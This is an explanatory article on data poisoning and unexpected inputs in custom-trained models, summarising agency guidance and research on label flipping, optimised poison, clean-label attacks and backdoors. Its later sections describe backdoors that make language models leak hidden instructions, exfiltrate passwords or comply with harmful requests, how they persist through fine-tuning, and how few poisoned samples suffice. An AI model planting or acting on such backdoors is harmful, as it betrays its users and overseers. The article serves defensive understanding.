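# Data poisoning and unexpected inputs in custom-trained AI models, and how to design against them

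## What is a custom-trained model, and where can bad data reach it?

A custom-trained model is a machine-learning model that an organisation builds for one narrow job, using data it has chosen. Typical jobs are predicting when a machine will break down, screening job applications and sorting images. Builders either train the model from scratch or adapt an existing one, which may be a large language model. Either way, the model's behaviour comes from examples rather than from written rules for, say, telling a worn bearing from a sound one. Anyone who can alter the data can therefore alter how the system decides, according to guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies (NSA, 2025).

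A custom-trained model can misbehave because someone tampered with its training data, which is called data poisoning. It can also misbehave when, during use, it receives an unexpected input, meaning one its designers did not plan for. Some unexpected inputs are adversarial examples, which an attacker crafts to make the model err, usually by slightly changing an ordinary input. Others are out-of-distribution inputs, which differ materially from the training data and often involve no attacker.

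### A model that predicts machine failures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) describes a model of this kind in an outline of draft security controls for predictive AI. The model reads sensor data from equipment and predicts failures, and the system issues work orders for preventive maintenance. The operator then updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. The organisation owns the data, and the model may run on the organisation's own computers or in a supplier's cloud. NIST also describes a recruitment model that scans résumés submitted by the public, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening.

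A predictive maintenance model usually runs at a distance from the machines it monitors. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, places predictive maintenance at the site-wide level of a plant. At that level, the model uses data from a historian, a database that logs equipment readings over time. A vibration reading may pass through a sensor, a local controller and a network before it reaches the historian, and a fault or an intruder at any of these points can change it.

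### How a model learns from examples

To train the maintenance model, engineers collect past stretches of sensor readings and label each one with what happened next, say 1 if the machine failed within a week and 0 if it did not. Write xᵢ for the readings in example i and yᵢ for its label. The model is a function f that turns readings into a prediction, and it contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, give the usual procedure. A loss function L scores each prediction against its label. With squared loss, a prediction of 0.2 for a machine that failed costs (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and a prediction of 0.9 costs only 0.01. Training means finding parameters that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

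average loss = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

The computer does this in small steps. At each step, it works out which change in the parameters would raise the average loss fastest, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Every example has the same weight in that sum. The procedure does not distinguish a true record from a forged one or a technician's typing error, so a flexible model that fits its data closely will fit the false records too.

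Builders check the trained model on a test set, examples they kept out of training. A much larger loss on the test set than on the training set indicates overfitting, which means the model reproduces its training examples and does badly on new ones. But the test set nearly always comes from the same collection as the training set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes generalisation as performance that carries over to fresh examples from the same distribution. A good test score is therefore evidence of how the model will perform on more inputs of the same kind, but only weak evidence of how it will perform on anything else. If someone corrupted the records before the builder split them, the test set is corrupted too.

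### Why good behaviour stays near the training distribution

The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases in the training data. Frequency matters because, as Duarte and colleagues point out, a classifier uses each class's share of the training data as its prior probability. Builders often balance the classes, with half failures and half normal running, although real failures are far rarer. If a model trained that way gives a machine a 90% chance of failing, but only one machine in a hundred really fails, Bayes' theorem lowers the chance to about 8%. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it requires knowing how often failures occur both in the training data and in real use. Builders who lack either figure should not read the output as a probability.

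Even without an attack, a model can lose much of its accuracy when its inputs come from machines unlike those it was trained on. In *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort vibration recordings of bearings (the parts that let a shaft turn) into five classes, one healthy and four faulty. When they mixed ten public datasets and tested the model on a random tenth of the recordings, which came from the same machines as the training recordings, accuracy was 99.40%. They then withheld one dataset at a time and trained on the other nine. Accuracy fell below 50% on nine of the ten withheld datasets. On one of them, XJTU, it was 20.26%, about what guessing among five classes would give. The machines differed in bearing type and size, sensor position and background noise.

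It is hard to say in advance how close an input must be to the training data for a model to handle it well. Zou and colleagues also withheld single operating conditions from training, and they attribute the bad results mainly to speeds and loads at the edge of the training range, but their figures don't all fit this explanation. On one dataset, accuracy was 87.84% at the slowest speed, which is at the edge, and only 56.84% at 40 revolutions per second, even though the training data included both slower and faster speeds.

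### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. Duarte and colleagues describe the builder as first changing the model where the new task requires it, for instance by giving it a different kind of output, and then updating some or all of the parameters with the new data. The builder is still minimising an average loss, but the parameters start from values that already encode patterns from an earlier, usually much larger dataset, so far fewer new examples are needed.

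Zou and colleagues' fault model is an example of this, since they built it around Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it again for each withheld dataset, using five labelled samples per class under each of up to three operating conditions. This raised accuracy on the XJTU dataset from 20.26% to 95.63%. Final accuracy on the other nine datasets ranged from 57% to 100%.

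This helps builders who have little data, but it also means that a few dozen records can change much of what a model does. A few dozen bad records could plausibly do the same, though Zou and colleagues tested no attack. A fine-tuned model also depends on the data used to train the original model, which the builder did not choose and usually cannot inspect. The NSA warns that inaccurate material in one model can compromise other models built on it.

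### Two entry points

Bad data can reach the maintenance model through its training data or through the live readings it receives in use. The training data include old sensor histories, their labels and the maintenance records behind each update. Live readings also become training data later, when the model is updated using them and the repair records that follow. Someone who can file false maintenance reports can corrupt the model without access to it or the computer it runs on. NSA therefore wants operators to hold new data and user feedback to the same security standard as the original training data.

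In this plant, a contractor might poison the data by recording failing pumps as healthy over several months. A crafted input might be a vibration signal altered slightly to make the model pass a failing pump as healthy. An accident might be a replacement sensor that reports in different units. NSA lists a change of units among the common causes of data drift, the gradual or sudden departure of live inputs from the training data. It also lists new kinds of input, such as new malware, and changes in what an input means, as when a merger changes who normally opens which files. CISA adds that a change to the production process can also cause drift.

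It is hard to tell from the symptoms whether a model's problem is an accident or an attack. NSA's rule of thumb is that slow decline suggests drift, while abrupt and dramatic change makes an attacker more likely. The rule may help an operator decide where to look first, but it cannot establish the cause. The change of units on NSA's list is abrupt but innocent. A patient attacker can work gradually, and some poisoned models perform normally until the attacker chooses otherwise.

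### What an attacker may want

The usual vocabulary for deliberate attacks comes from NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. During training, an attacker may control part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. During deployment, the attacker alters inputs or sends queries to the finished model. The attacker's broad goal may be to break the system's availability, violate its integrity or extract private information from it. Privacy attacks are a separate problem, since a model can leak its training data while still performing its task well.

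An attacker who poisons data may want to make the model worse overall. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on availability. The term makes sense for a maintenance model that raises so many false alarms that the staff switch it off. Researchers often study these attacks by flipping labels, for example marking failures as normal. Because the damage is general, an ordinary test on clean data has a fair chance of revealing it.

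Other attackers use targeted poisoning to cause errors only on chosen cases. The contractor may want wrong predictions for one compressor while every other prediction stays correct. Testing will not reveal these errors if the test set doesn't include that compressor.

A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In a vibration signal, the trigger could be a short, faint pattern that no healthy or failing machine produces. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts backdoors with label flipping, noting that a model with a backdoor may remain highly accurate on clean data and still be compromised on inputs the attacker selects. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) designed triggers for models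 that detect and locate faults in systems such as power grids, and their attack succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned. An outsider would struggle to reach a tenth of a plant's records, so the result is stronger evidence that the attack works on such models than that it is easy to carry out.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs in use. This requirement is a real obstacle to attacking the maintenance model, because the attacker must plant records and later get the trigger into a sensor signal. It is a much smaller obstacle for the recruitment model, since anybody may submit a résumé and the operator may later train on it. If an organisation has outsourced the training, whoever does the work can also insert a backdoor through the code, without poisoning the training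 data.

Attackers also differ in what they control and what they know. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can submit data but someone else labels it, so the altered examples still carry labels that look correct. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers it returns. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and regard white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. Results from one setting don't necessarily apply to the other.

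The taxonomy notes that design and implementation flaws can make a system inaccurate with no adversary present, but it deliberately leaves such failures out of scope. That is sensible for a document about attacks, but a builder who works only from its list will find no entry for the replaced sensor, or for the unfamiliar machine on which Zou and colleagues' model did no better than chance. The guidance from NSA and CISA is broader and covers drift as well as tampering.

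### What a narrow purpose changes

A narrow job usually means a small dataset. In predictive maintenance, labelled records of machines running to failure are scarce and expensive because companies typically repair equipment before it fails catastrophically, according to the review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026). Practitioners often use test benches, simulations or the few public datasets instead. Records of the failures that do occur matter most, and *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption* (2026) stresses that these failures are not all alike.

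In a hypothetical dataset of 20,000 records, 200 are failures, and 20 of those are gearbox failures. A model that always predicts "no failure" would be 99% accurate. Someone who relabeled the 20 gearbox failures as normal would change only 0.1% of the dataset but remove every example of a gearbox failure, and overall accuracy would hardly change. Even without an attacker, models are less reliable on classes with few examples. In Zou and colleagues' mixed test, 97.4% of the model's cage-fault diagnoses were correct, compared with more than 99% for each of the other four classes. They attributed the difference to the shortage of cage-fault examples.

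Small private datasets probably also get less scrutiny. Thousands of people may use a public benchmark, and some of them will report errors, while a plant's maintenance log may have two or three regular readers. This is an inference from circumstances, not a measured result. Privacy does have an advantage, because a stranger cannot edit the log as easily as a web page.

A narrow purpose makes a model's inputs easier to check. A general chatbot has to accept almost any text, but the builder of a maintenance model can specify its operating domain, meaning the inputs and conditions the model is meant for, in some detail. The specification can list the machine types, the sensor and its position, the sampling rate, and the limits on speed and temperature. Zou and colleagues' model already takes the bearing's type and dimensions, the speed and the load as inputs, so a program could compare these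 values with the training records before anyone relies on the diagnosis. NIST's outline proposes, among other controls, restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats.

A language model fine-tuned for a narrow task is in between. If it sorts technicians' notes into fault categories, the builder can fix the permitted length, the language and the set of allowed answers, but the notes are still free text. Similarly, a program can check a résumé's file format far more easily than its contents. Even for sensor data, a range check will catch a replacement sensor that reports in the wrong units only if its readings fall outside the limits, and it will miss a crafted signal whose values are all plausible.

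## How does poisoned training data change what a model does?

Data poisoning works through ordinary training, which fits a model to false examples as readily as to true ones. Researchers have studied four main methods: label flipping, examples computed to degrade the whole model, correctly labelled examples meant to change the output for a single case, and backdoors.

### Label flipping

Label flipping changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes random flips from flips an attacker selects for their effect, and the selected flips can do far more harm.

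Suppose the maintenance records contain 100 almost identical vibration readings, each followed by a failure and so labelled 1. Under squared loss, the best single prediction for the group is the average of its labels. If someone relabels 20 of the readings as 0, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.8, and a system that raises an alarm above 0.5 still does so. If someone relabels 60, the prediction falls to 0.4 and the system no longer raises the alarm. Label flips scattered over the whole dataset therefore tend not to change a flexible model's decisions, but the same number concentrated on one kind of case can reverse them.

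Experiments with random label flips roughly fit this picture. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* used small images of handwritten digits and of clothing, with ten classes each. With 20% of the training labels wrong, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, lost seven points on the digits and five on the clothing. The experimenters chose each wrong label at random from the other nine classes, so no single wrong answer got many votes, which probably helped the forest.

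Label flips are more dangerous when they all go in the same direction. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a small experimental classifier that separates network attacks from normal traffic. Relabelling 5% or 10% of the training attacks as normal had no measurable effect. At 15%, the model let through 38.7% of the attacks in the test set, and all five training runs ended at nearly the same degraded accuracy. The threshold is specific to this model and dataset, but the result shows that a small increase in poisoned data can cause a large increase in damage.

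In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) tested label flips confined to a rare class, as in the gearbox example. The network had to recognise vehicles from street recordings, 2.7% of which were of trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars, the model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Dahme points out that misclassifying every example of a class can lower overall accuracy by no more than that class's share of the data, which is true as long as the other classes are unaffected.

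The experiment is weaker evidence. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, although misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by about 2.6 points if the clean model had recognised them. The clean model may already have been mistaking many of them for something other than cars. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks in one run, but puts the number of trucks in the training set at about 182.

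Poisoning can also affect some industrial plant models that are trained without labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor industrial control systems for attacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent data because the normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to treat those signals as normal, so that it misses the real attack.

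### Poison computed to do the most damage

The builder will minimise the training loss whatever the data contain. An attacker who knows this can work out how the finished model would respond to different poison and choose the worst. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, state this as a two-level problem. Let T be the clean training data, P the poison, and V a set of clean examples on which the attacker wants the model to fail:

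attacker: choose P to maximise the error on V of the model with parameters θ*

builder: θ* = the parameters that minimise the training loss on T and P together

The builder's optimization problem is nested inside the attacker's, because every change to P produces a new θ*. The same formula describes an attack that degrades the whole model if V covers ordinary cases of all kinds, or a targeted attack if V holds only the cases the attacker cares about.

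A small example shows how much one point can do. Take a model that predicts y = wx, a straight line through the origin with slope w, and nine training points that all lie at (1, 1). Squared loss is smallest at

w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x²) = 9/9 = 1

and the line passes through every point. Now add one point at (10, −10). The upper sum becomes 9 − 100 = −91 and the lower sum becomes 9 + 100 = 109, so the slope is −91/109, or about −0.83. A single record out of ten has reversed the direction of the relationship, and for an input of 1 the model now predicts −0.83 instead of 1.

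The poisoned point has this much influence because it lies far from the origin. Changing the slope moves the line ten times as far at x = 10 as at x = 1, so the same error in slope produces a squared error a hundred times as large. The fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes that the points would give on their own, with weights x². The nine clean points each give a slope of 1 with weight 1, and the poisoned point gives a slope of −1 with weight 100. Keeping the old slope would leave a squared error of 400 at the poisoned point, while moving to −0.83 brings the total over all ten points down to about 33. The ruined line therefore fits much better by squared error, which is the only measure the training procedure uses.

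Limiting the values that data points can take reduces the effect of poisoning. If x and y must stay between −1 and 1, a poisoned point at (1, −1) lowers the slope only to 0.8. Jagielski and colleagues similarly scaled all their data to lie between 0 and 1 and kept the poison in that range. The attacker needed more points, but the damage was still severe. On a public dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, poison making up 8% of the training data changed the median patient's predicted dose by 75%. At 20%, the median change was 139% for one common type of linear model.

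Jagielski and colleagues found that an attacker did not need the real training data, because poison computed on a substitute dataset usually worked about as well, with some exceptions on house prices. The attacks did relatively less harm where a straight line fitted the clean data badly. The researchers suggest that poison can sit further from the clean points when those points lie close to a line. Poisoning may therefore do relatively more harm at a plant whose sensor readings closely follow a simple physical law, although the researchers did not test this.

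*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an earlier attack on a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. The attack moved a poisoned point step by step in whichever direction most increased the error on separate validation data. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single point raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%, but the method required full knowledge of the learning algorithm and its training data.

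For a linear model, the attacker can compute exactly how θ* moves when a poisoned point moves. This calculation is much harder for large neural networks. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) explains that the same method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. A modest network with a million parameters would require on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. The method also assumes that training reaches an exact optimum, which generally doesn't happen with deep networks. Attackers of deep networks therefore rely on approximations.

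Approximations can still work even for an attacker who can change only labels. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker flips the labels that push each training step furthest from the direction it would take without the attack. Altering 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

### Clean-label poisoning of one chosen case

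An attacker who cannot change the labels can exploit the difference between what a person sees in an example and what the model computes from it. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses a boundary in the space of those features to separate the classes. Two images can look quite different to a person but have nearly the same features.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this gap, known as feature collision. The attacker wants the model to mistake one particular image, the target t, for another class. The attacker takes an ordinary image b from that other class and looks for a poisoned image p that makes the following sum small, where φ(p) stands for the features of p:

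‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

The first term is small when the poison has the same features as the target, the second is small when the poison looks like the ordinary image b, and β sets the balance between them. Suppose the target is a picture of a fish and b is a picture of a dog. The poison looks like a dog, so an honest labeller calls it a dog, but its features lie among those of the fish, next to the target's. To fit the label, training has to move the boundary so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the target usually ends up there too. The attacker never alters the target image, which is useful if it will come from a camera the attacker cannot reach.

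Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on an already trained image network, retraining only its last layer to separate dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and one poisoned image, and all of them succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The boundary between the two classes turned by an average of 23 degrees.

The researchers do not expect the attack to succeed every time in other settings. The model's last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Organisations with little data are often in the same position, since retraining only the last layer is a way to adapt a model that takes little computing power.

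The attack was much less reliable when training could change all the layers. In a test with a smaller network, a single poisoned image failed because training adjusted the early layers, moving the poison's features back to the class it visibly belonged to and leaving the target's features where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded about 60% of the time. This time, training moved the target's features across the boundary between the classes, while the boundary itself barely moved. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on targets that were unusual for their class, compared with 53% for random ones. By analogy, an unusual compressor in a plant might be an easier target than a typical one.

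Feature collision depends on the attacker knowing φ. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) notes that different networks produce different features, so a poison that collides with the target in one network may not do so in another. This protects a builder who trains from scratch more than one who starts from a popular public model. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have tested nearly all targeted clean-label attacks only on images. It is an open question whether they would work as well on a table of sensor readings.

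### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker wants to control the model's output on every input that carries a trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the design that later work still uses as its reference point. They copied some of the training images, added a small mark to each copy as the trigger, changed the copies' labels to the output they wanted, and trained the network on the original images and the marked copies together.

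For handwritten digits, one of their marks was a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in the original images. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network classified at least 99.9% of the marked images as the attacker intended. They then trained a detector of US traffic signs with a trigger the size of a sticky note. It classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned model. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

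A backdoored model can keep its ordinary accuracy because the poison does not contradict the clean data. Flipped labels give similar inputs different answers, and the model has to compromise between them. Marked images differ from clean ones in one consistent way, so the model can satisfy both sets of labels at once. In the simplest case, its score for the attacker's class is

score = ordinary evidence + c × (trigger present)

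where the last term is 1 if the trigger is there and 0 if it is not. Training can make c as large as the poisoned labels require without changing a single prediction on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues found something close to this inside the traffic-sign network, where three groups of artificial neurons became active only when the trigger was in the picture. A test set without the trigger never exercises them.

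Attackers can backdoor very simple models too. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports that a white 3×3-pixel square made two linear models and a random forest predict the attacker's chosen class in 96.7% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on clean data fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The random forest had resisted random label flips best, but it was among the easiest to backdoor.

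A model learns a trigger the same way it learns any other highly predictive feature. A model that learns to associate a certain machine's electrical hum with failure, because that machine happened to fail often, has picked up much the same kind of rule by accident. This similarity is one reason backdoors are hard to detect. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

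Poisoning meant to affect only marked inputs can also cause errors on clean ones. Gu and colleagues saw the error on clean digits rise as marked images made up more of the training data. Dahme stamped a patch on the 48 relabelled truck recordings, and the model misread 94.87% of trucks both with and without the patch. So few correctly labelled truck examples were left that the wrong labels alone caused the errors.

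### Classifiers, regression models and language models

Poisoning a classifier has no visible effect until it moves an input across the boundary between two classes, and each wrong label is wrong by a fixed amount. A regression model predicts a number, such as the days until a bearing fails, so an attacker can also choose how wrong each training answer is. Jagielski and colleagues found that choosing the inputs and answers together could make the error almost seven times as large as an earlier style of attack designed for classifiers did. Predictions can also shift gradually, so a forecast could move from 30 days to 45 without any single prediction looking absurd.

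When a language model is fine-tuned, the "label" in each example is the whole response. The loss adds up how improbable the model's predictions made each successive piece of that response. A poisoned example can therefore teach an entire behaviour, such as revealing confidential instructions, as well as a wrong category. A model that only sorts technicians' notes into fixed categories differs little from an ordinary classifier, except that triggers can take many more forms.

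The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which includes its own experiments, lists single words, long templates, topics and cues in another language as triggers. It also describes how further training can shift when a model refuses requests, without any trigger. Even harmless examples could weaken the safety behaviour of models that had already learned to follow instructions. Attack results did not carry over reliably from one model to another. For example, backdoors crossed between languages almost perfectly in reports on larger models, but failed completely on the models of one to four billion parameters tested in the survey.

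### How a backdoor survives fine-tuning

A builder who fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean data may still inherit a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The earlier layers, including the neurons that responded to the trigger, stayed fixed. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than an equivalent model without the backdoor, but only 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When they amplified those neurons twentyfold before handing over the network for retraining, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but clean accuracy also dropped, to 68.3%. In the retrained model, the trigger caused errors in general instead of one chosen answer.

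A backdoor's position in the network affects how well it survives fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning can change every layer. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) reported that backdoors planted in language models had success rates of up to 100% after fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) explained that ordinary fine-tuning tends to erase backdoors in the layers nearest the output, and reported that backdoors planted in the first layers lasted better.

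A little calculus shows why clean training does not simply erase the unwanted behaviour. Each step of fine-tuning moves the parameters a small distance η against the gradient of the clean loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. To a first approximation, the backdoor's own loss then changes by

−η × (clean gradient · backdoor gradient)

where the dot multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds up the results. If the gradients oppose each other, the sum is negative, the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor fades. If they are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the backdoor stays. If they agree, clean training strengthens it. No clean example contains the trigger, so nothing in the new data penalises the backdoor directly, and any erosion is a side effect of changing parameters that both behaviours share.

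Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested this on classifying text as positive or negative. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. Its gradient had a similarity of 0.20 to the clean gradient, on a scale from −1 to 1. A backdoor they designed for a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. This ranking supports the theory, but the drop to 70% does not quite fit it, because the formula predicts no erosion when similarity is positive. The formula is an approximation that holds only for small steps, and they measured similarity at one layer of the network, so the similarity figure is a rough guide.

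Larger changes to the model can remove much more of a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three language models that fix software. A marked comment in the code made the models send out a file of passwords. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% across the models. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks, left those rates almost unchanged. When the attacker strengthened the backdoor beforehand and brought its gradient closer to that of clean training, the mid-sized model's rate after fine-tuning was 74% instead of 20%.

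A careful buyer might still have rejected the largest of these models, because the backdoored version solved only 6.7% of a set of standard software tasks, compared with 33.7% for the clean original. Preserving ordinary performance appears to be harder for a broad skill like programming than for recognising digits.

A builder can also inherit a fault from one component of a larger system. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the component that processes images. The poisoned component gives marked images the features of a different picture, so the language model describes that picture instead.

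*MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the closest test for a narrow language task. It planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The trigger was the length of the input, so there was no suspicious word to search for. After fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean original.

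## How many poisoned examples does it take?

These methods work only if the attacker can plant enough poisoned examples. Researchers have usually stated the amount needed as a percentage of the training data. If that is the right measure, a builder who collects ten times as much clean data forces the attacker to plant ten times as many poisoned examples. If the attacker needs only a fixed number, the extra clean data gives no protection. A larger dataset may even be easier to attack, because more of it tends to come from sources that nobody has checked.

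### Two rules from one training procedure

Ordinary training can produce either rule. The percentage rule follows when the poisoned examples look just like the clean ones, as in the earlier example of relabelled vibration readings, where the model predicts the average label. With m false labels and k true ones, the false labels have a weight of m/(m + k) in that average, so ten times as many true labels require ten times as many false ones for the same effect.

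Now suppose that every poisoned example carries a trigger that appears nowhere in the clean data. Let w be the strength of the model's response to the trigger, which starts at 0 and which the attacker wants to bring to 1. Each poisoned example moves w by a fraction η of the remaining distance. A clean example does not contain the trigger, so it leaves w where it is. After m poisoned examples,

w = 1 − (1 − η)^m

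and the number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. If η is 0.05, 10 poisoned examples bring w to 0.40 and 50 bring it to 0.92, whether the rest of the dataset holds a thousand examples or a million.

The number of poisoned examples needed can be very small, though this is only a rough answer because clean training can erode a backdoor as a side effect. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The proof requires the poisoned example to be strong enough, so limiting the values an input may take should make the attack harder.

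### 250 documents in pretraining

The largest test of the fixed-number rule concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

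The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200 in every model with 250 or more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest standard model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed a fixed percentage, the largest model would have required more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

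The larger models were trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could cancel out. Souly and colleagues partly separated them by halving and doubling the clean text for the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models. This made little difference, so dilution itself seems to have had a weak effect.

They also took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. They suspect that the model has to make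 a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. In the formula above, a batch with many poisoned examples would count as one step instead of many.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor without removing it. But when the researchers gave the model some ordinary instruction training and then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This result is encouraging, but it makes the defence look more effective than it would be in practice, because whoever writes such examples must already know that the unwanted behaviour is answering in German.

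Producing gibberish and switching languages are both simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether an attacker would need more examples to teach a model something complicated, such as taking harmful actions as a software agent in particular circumstances. The figure of 250 comes from one attack on one range of models, so a builder should not assume that fewer than 250 suspicious documents are harmless.

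### A few dozen examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning took fewer. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poison taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They then searched for a simple formula that fitted the results and arrived at

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. The formula gives these rates:

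| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

Diluting the poison with more clean data matters when there are very few poisoned examples, but has almost no effect by 50. If the dataset is a hundred times as large, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the success rate at 80%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well and that small changes to the data can produce a different formula, so this one should not be extrapolated to much larger datasets.

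The researchers repeated the test through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, which again ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered far more than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

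The order of the data mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough for the attack to work well, but 20 were not. When they came first, later training on clean examples removed most of the backdoor, and after 100,000 clean examples the attack's success rate was close to zero. An attacker who contributes to a shared dataset usually cannot choose the order, but the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were mixed in at random.

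For every poisoned example in the Llama experiment, the researchers included a harmful question without the trigger, which the model was trained to refuse. Only the amount of harmless material grew from one dataset to the next. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data barely dilutes a backdoor, but it did not test the effect of adding more clean data that contradicts the poison.

### Ten examples in a thousand

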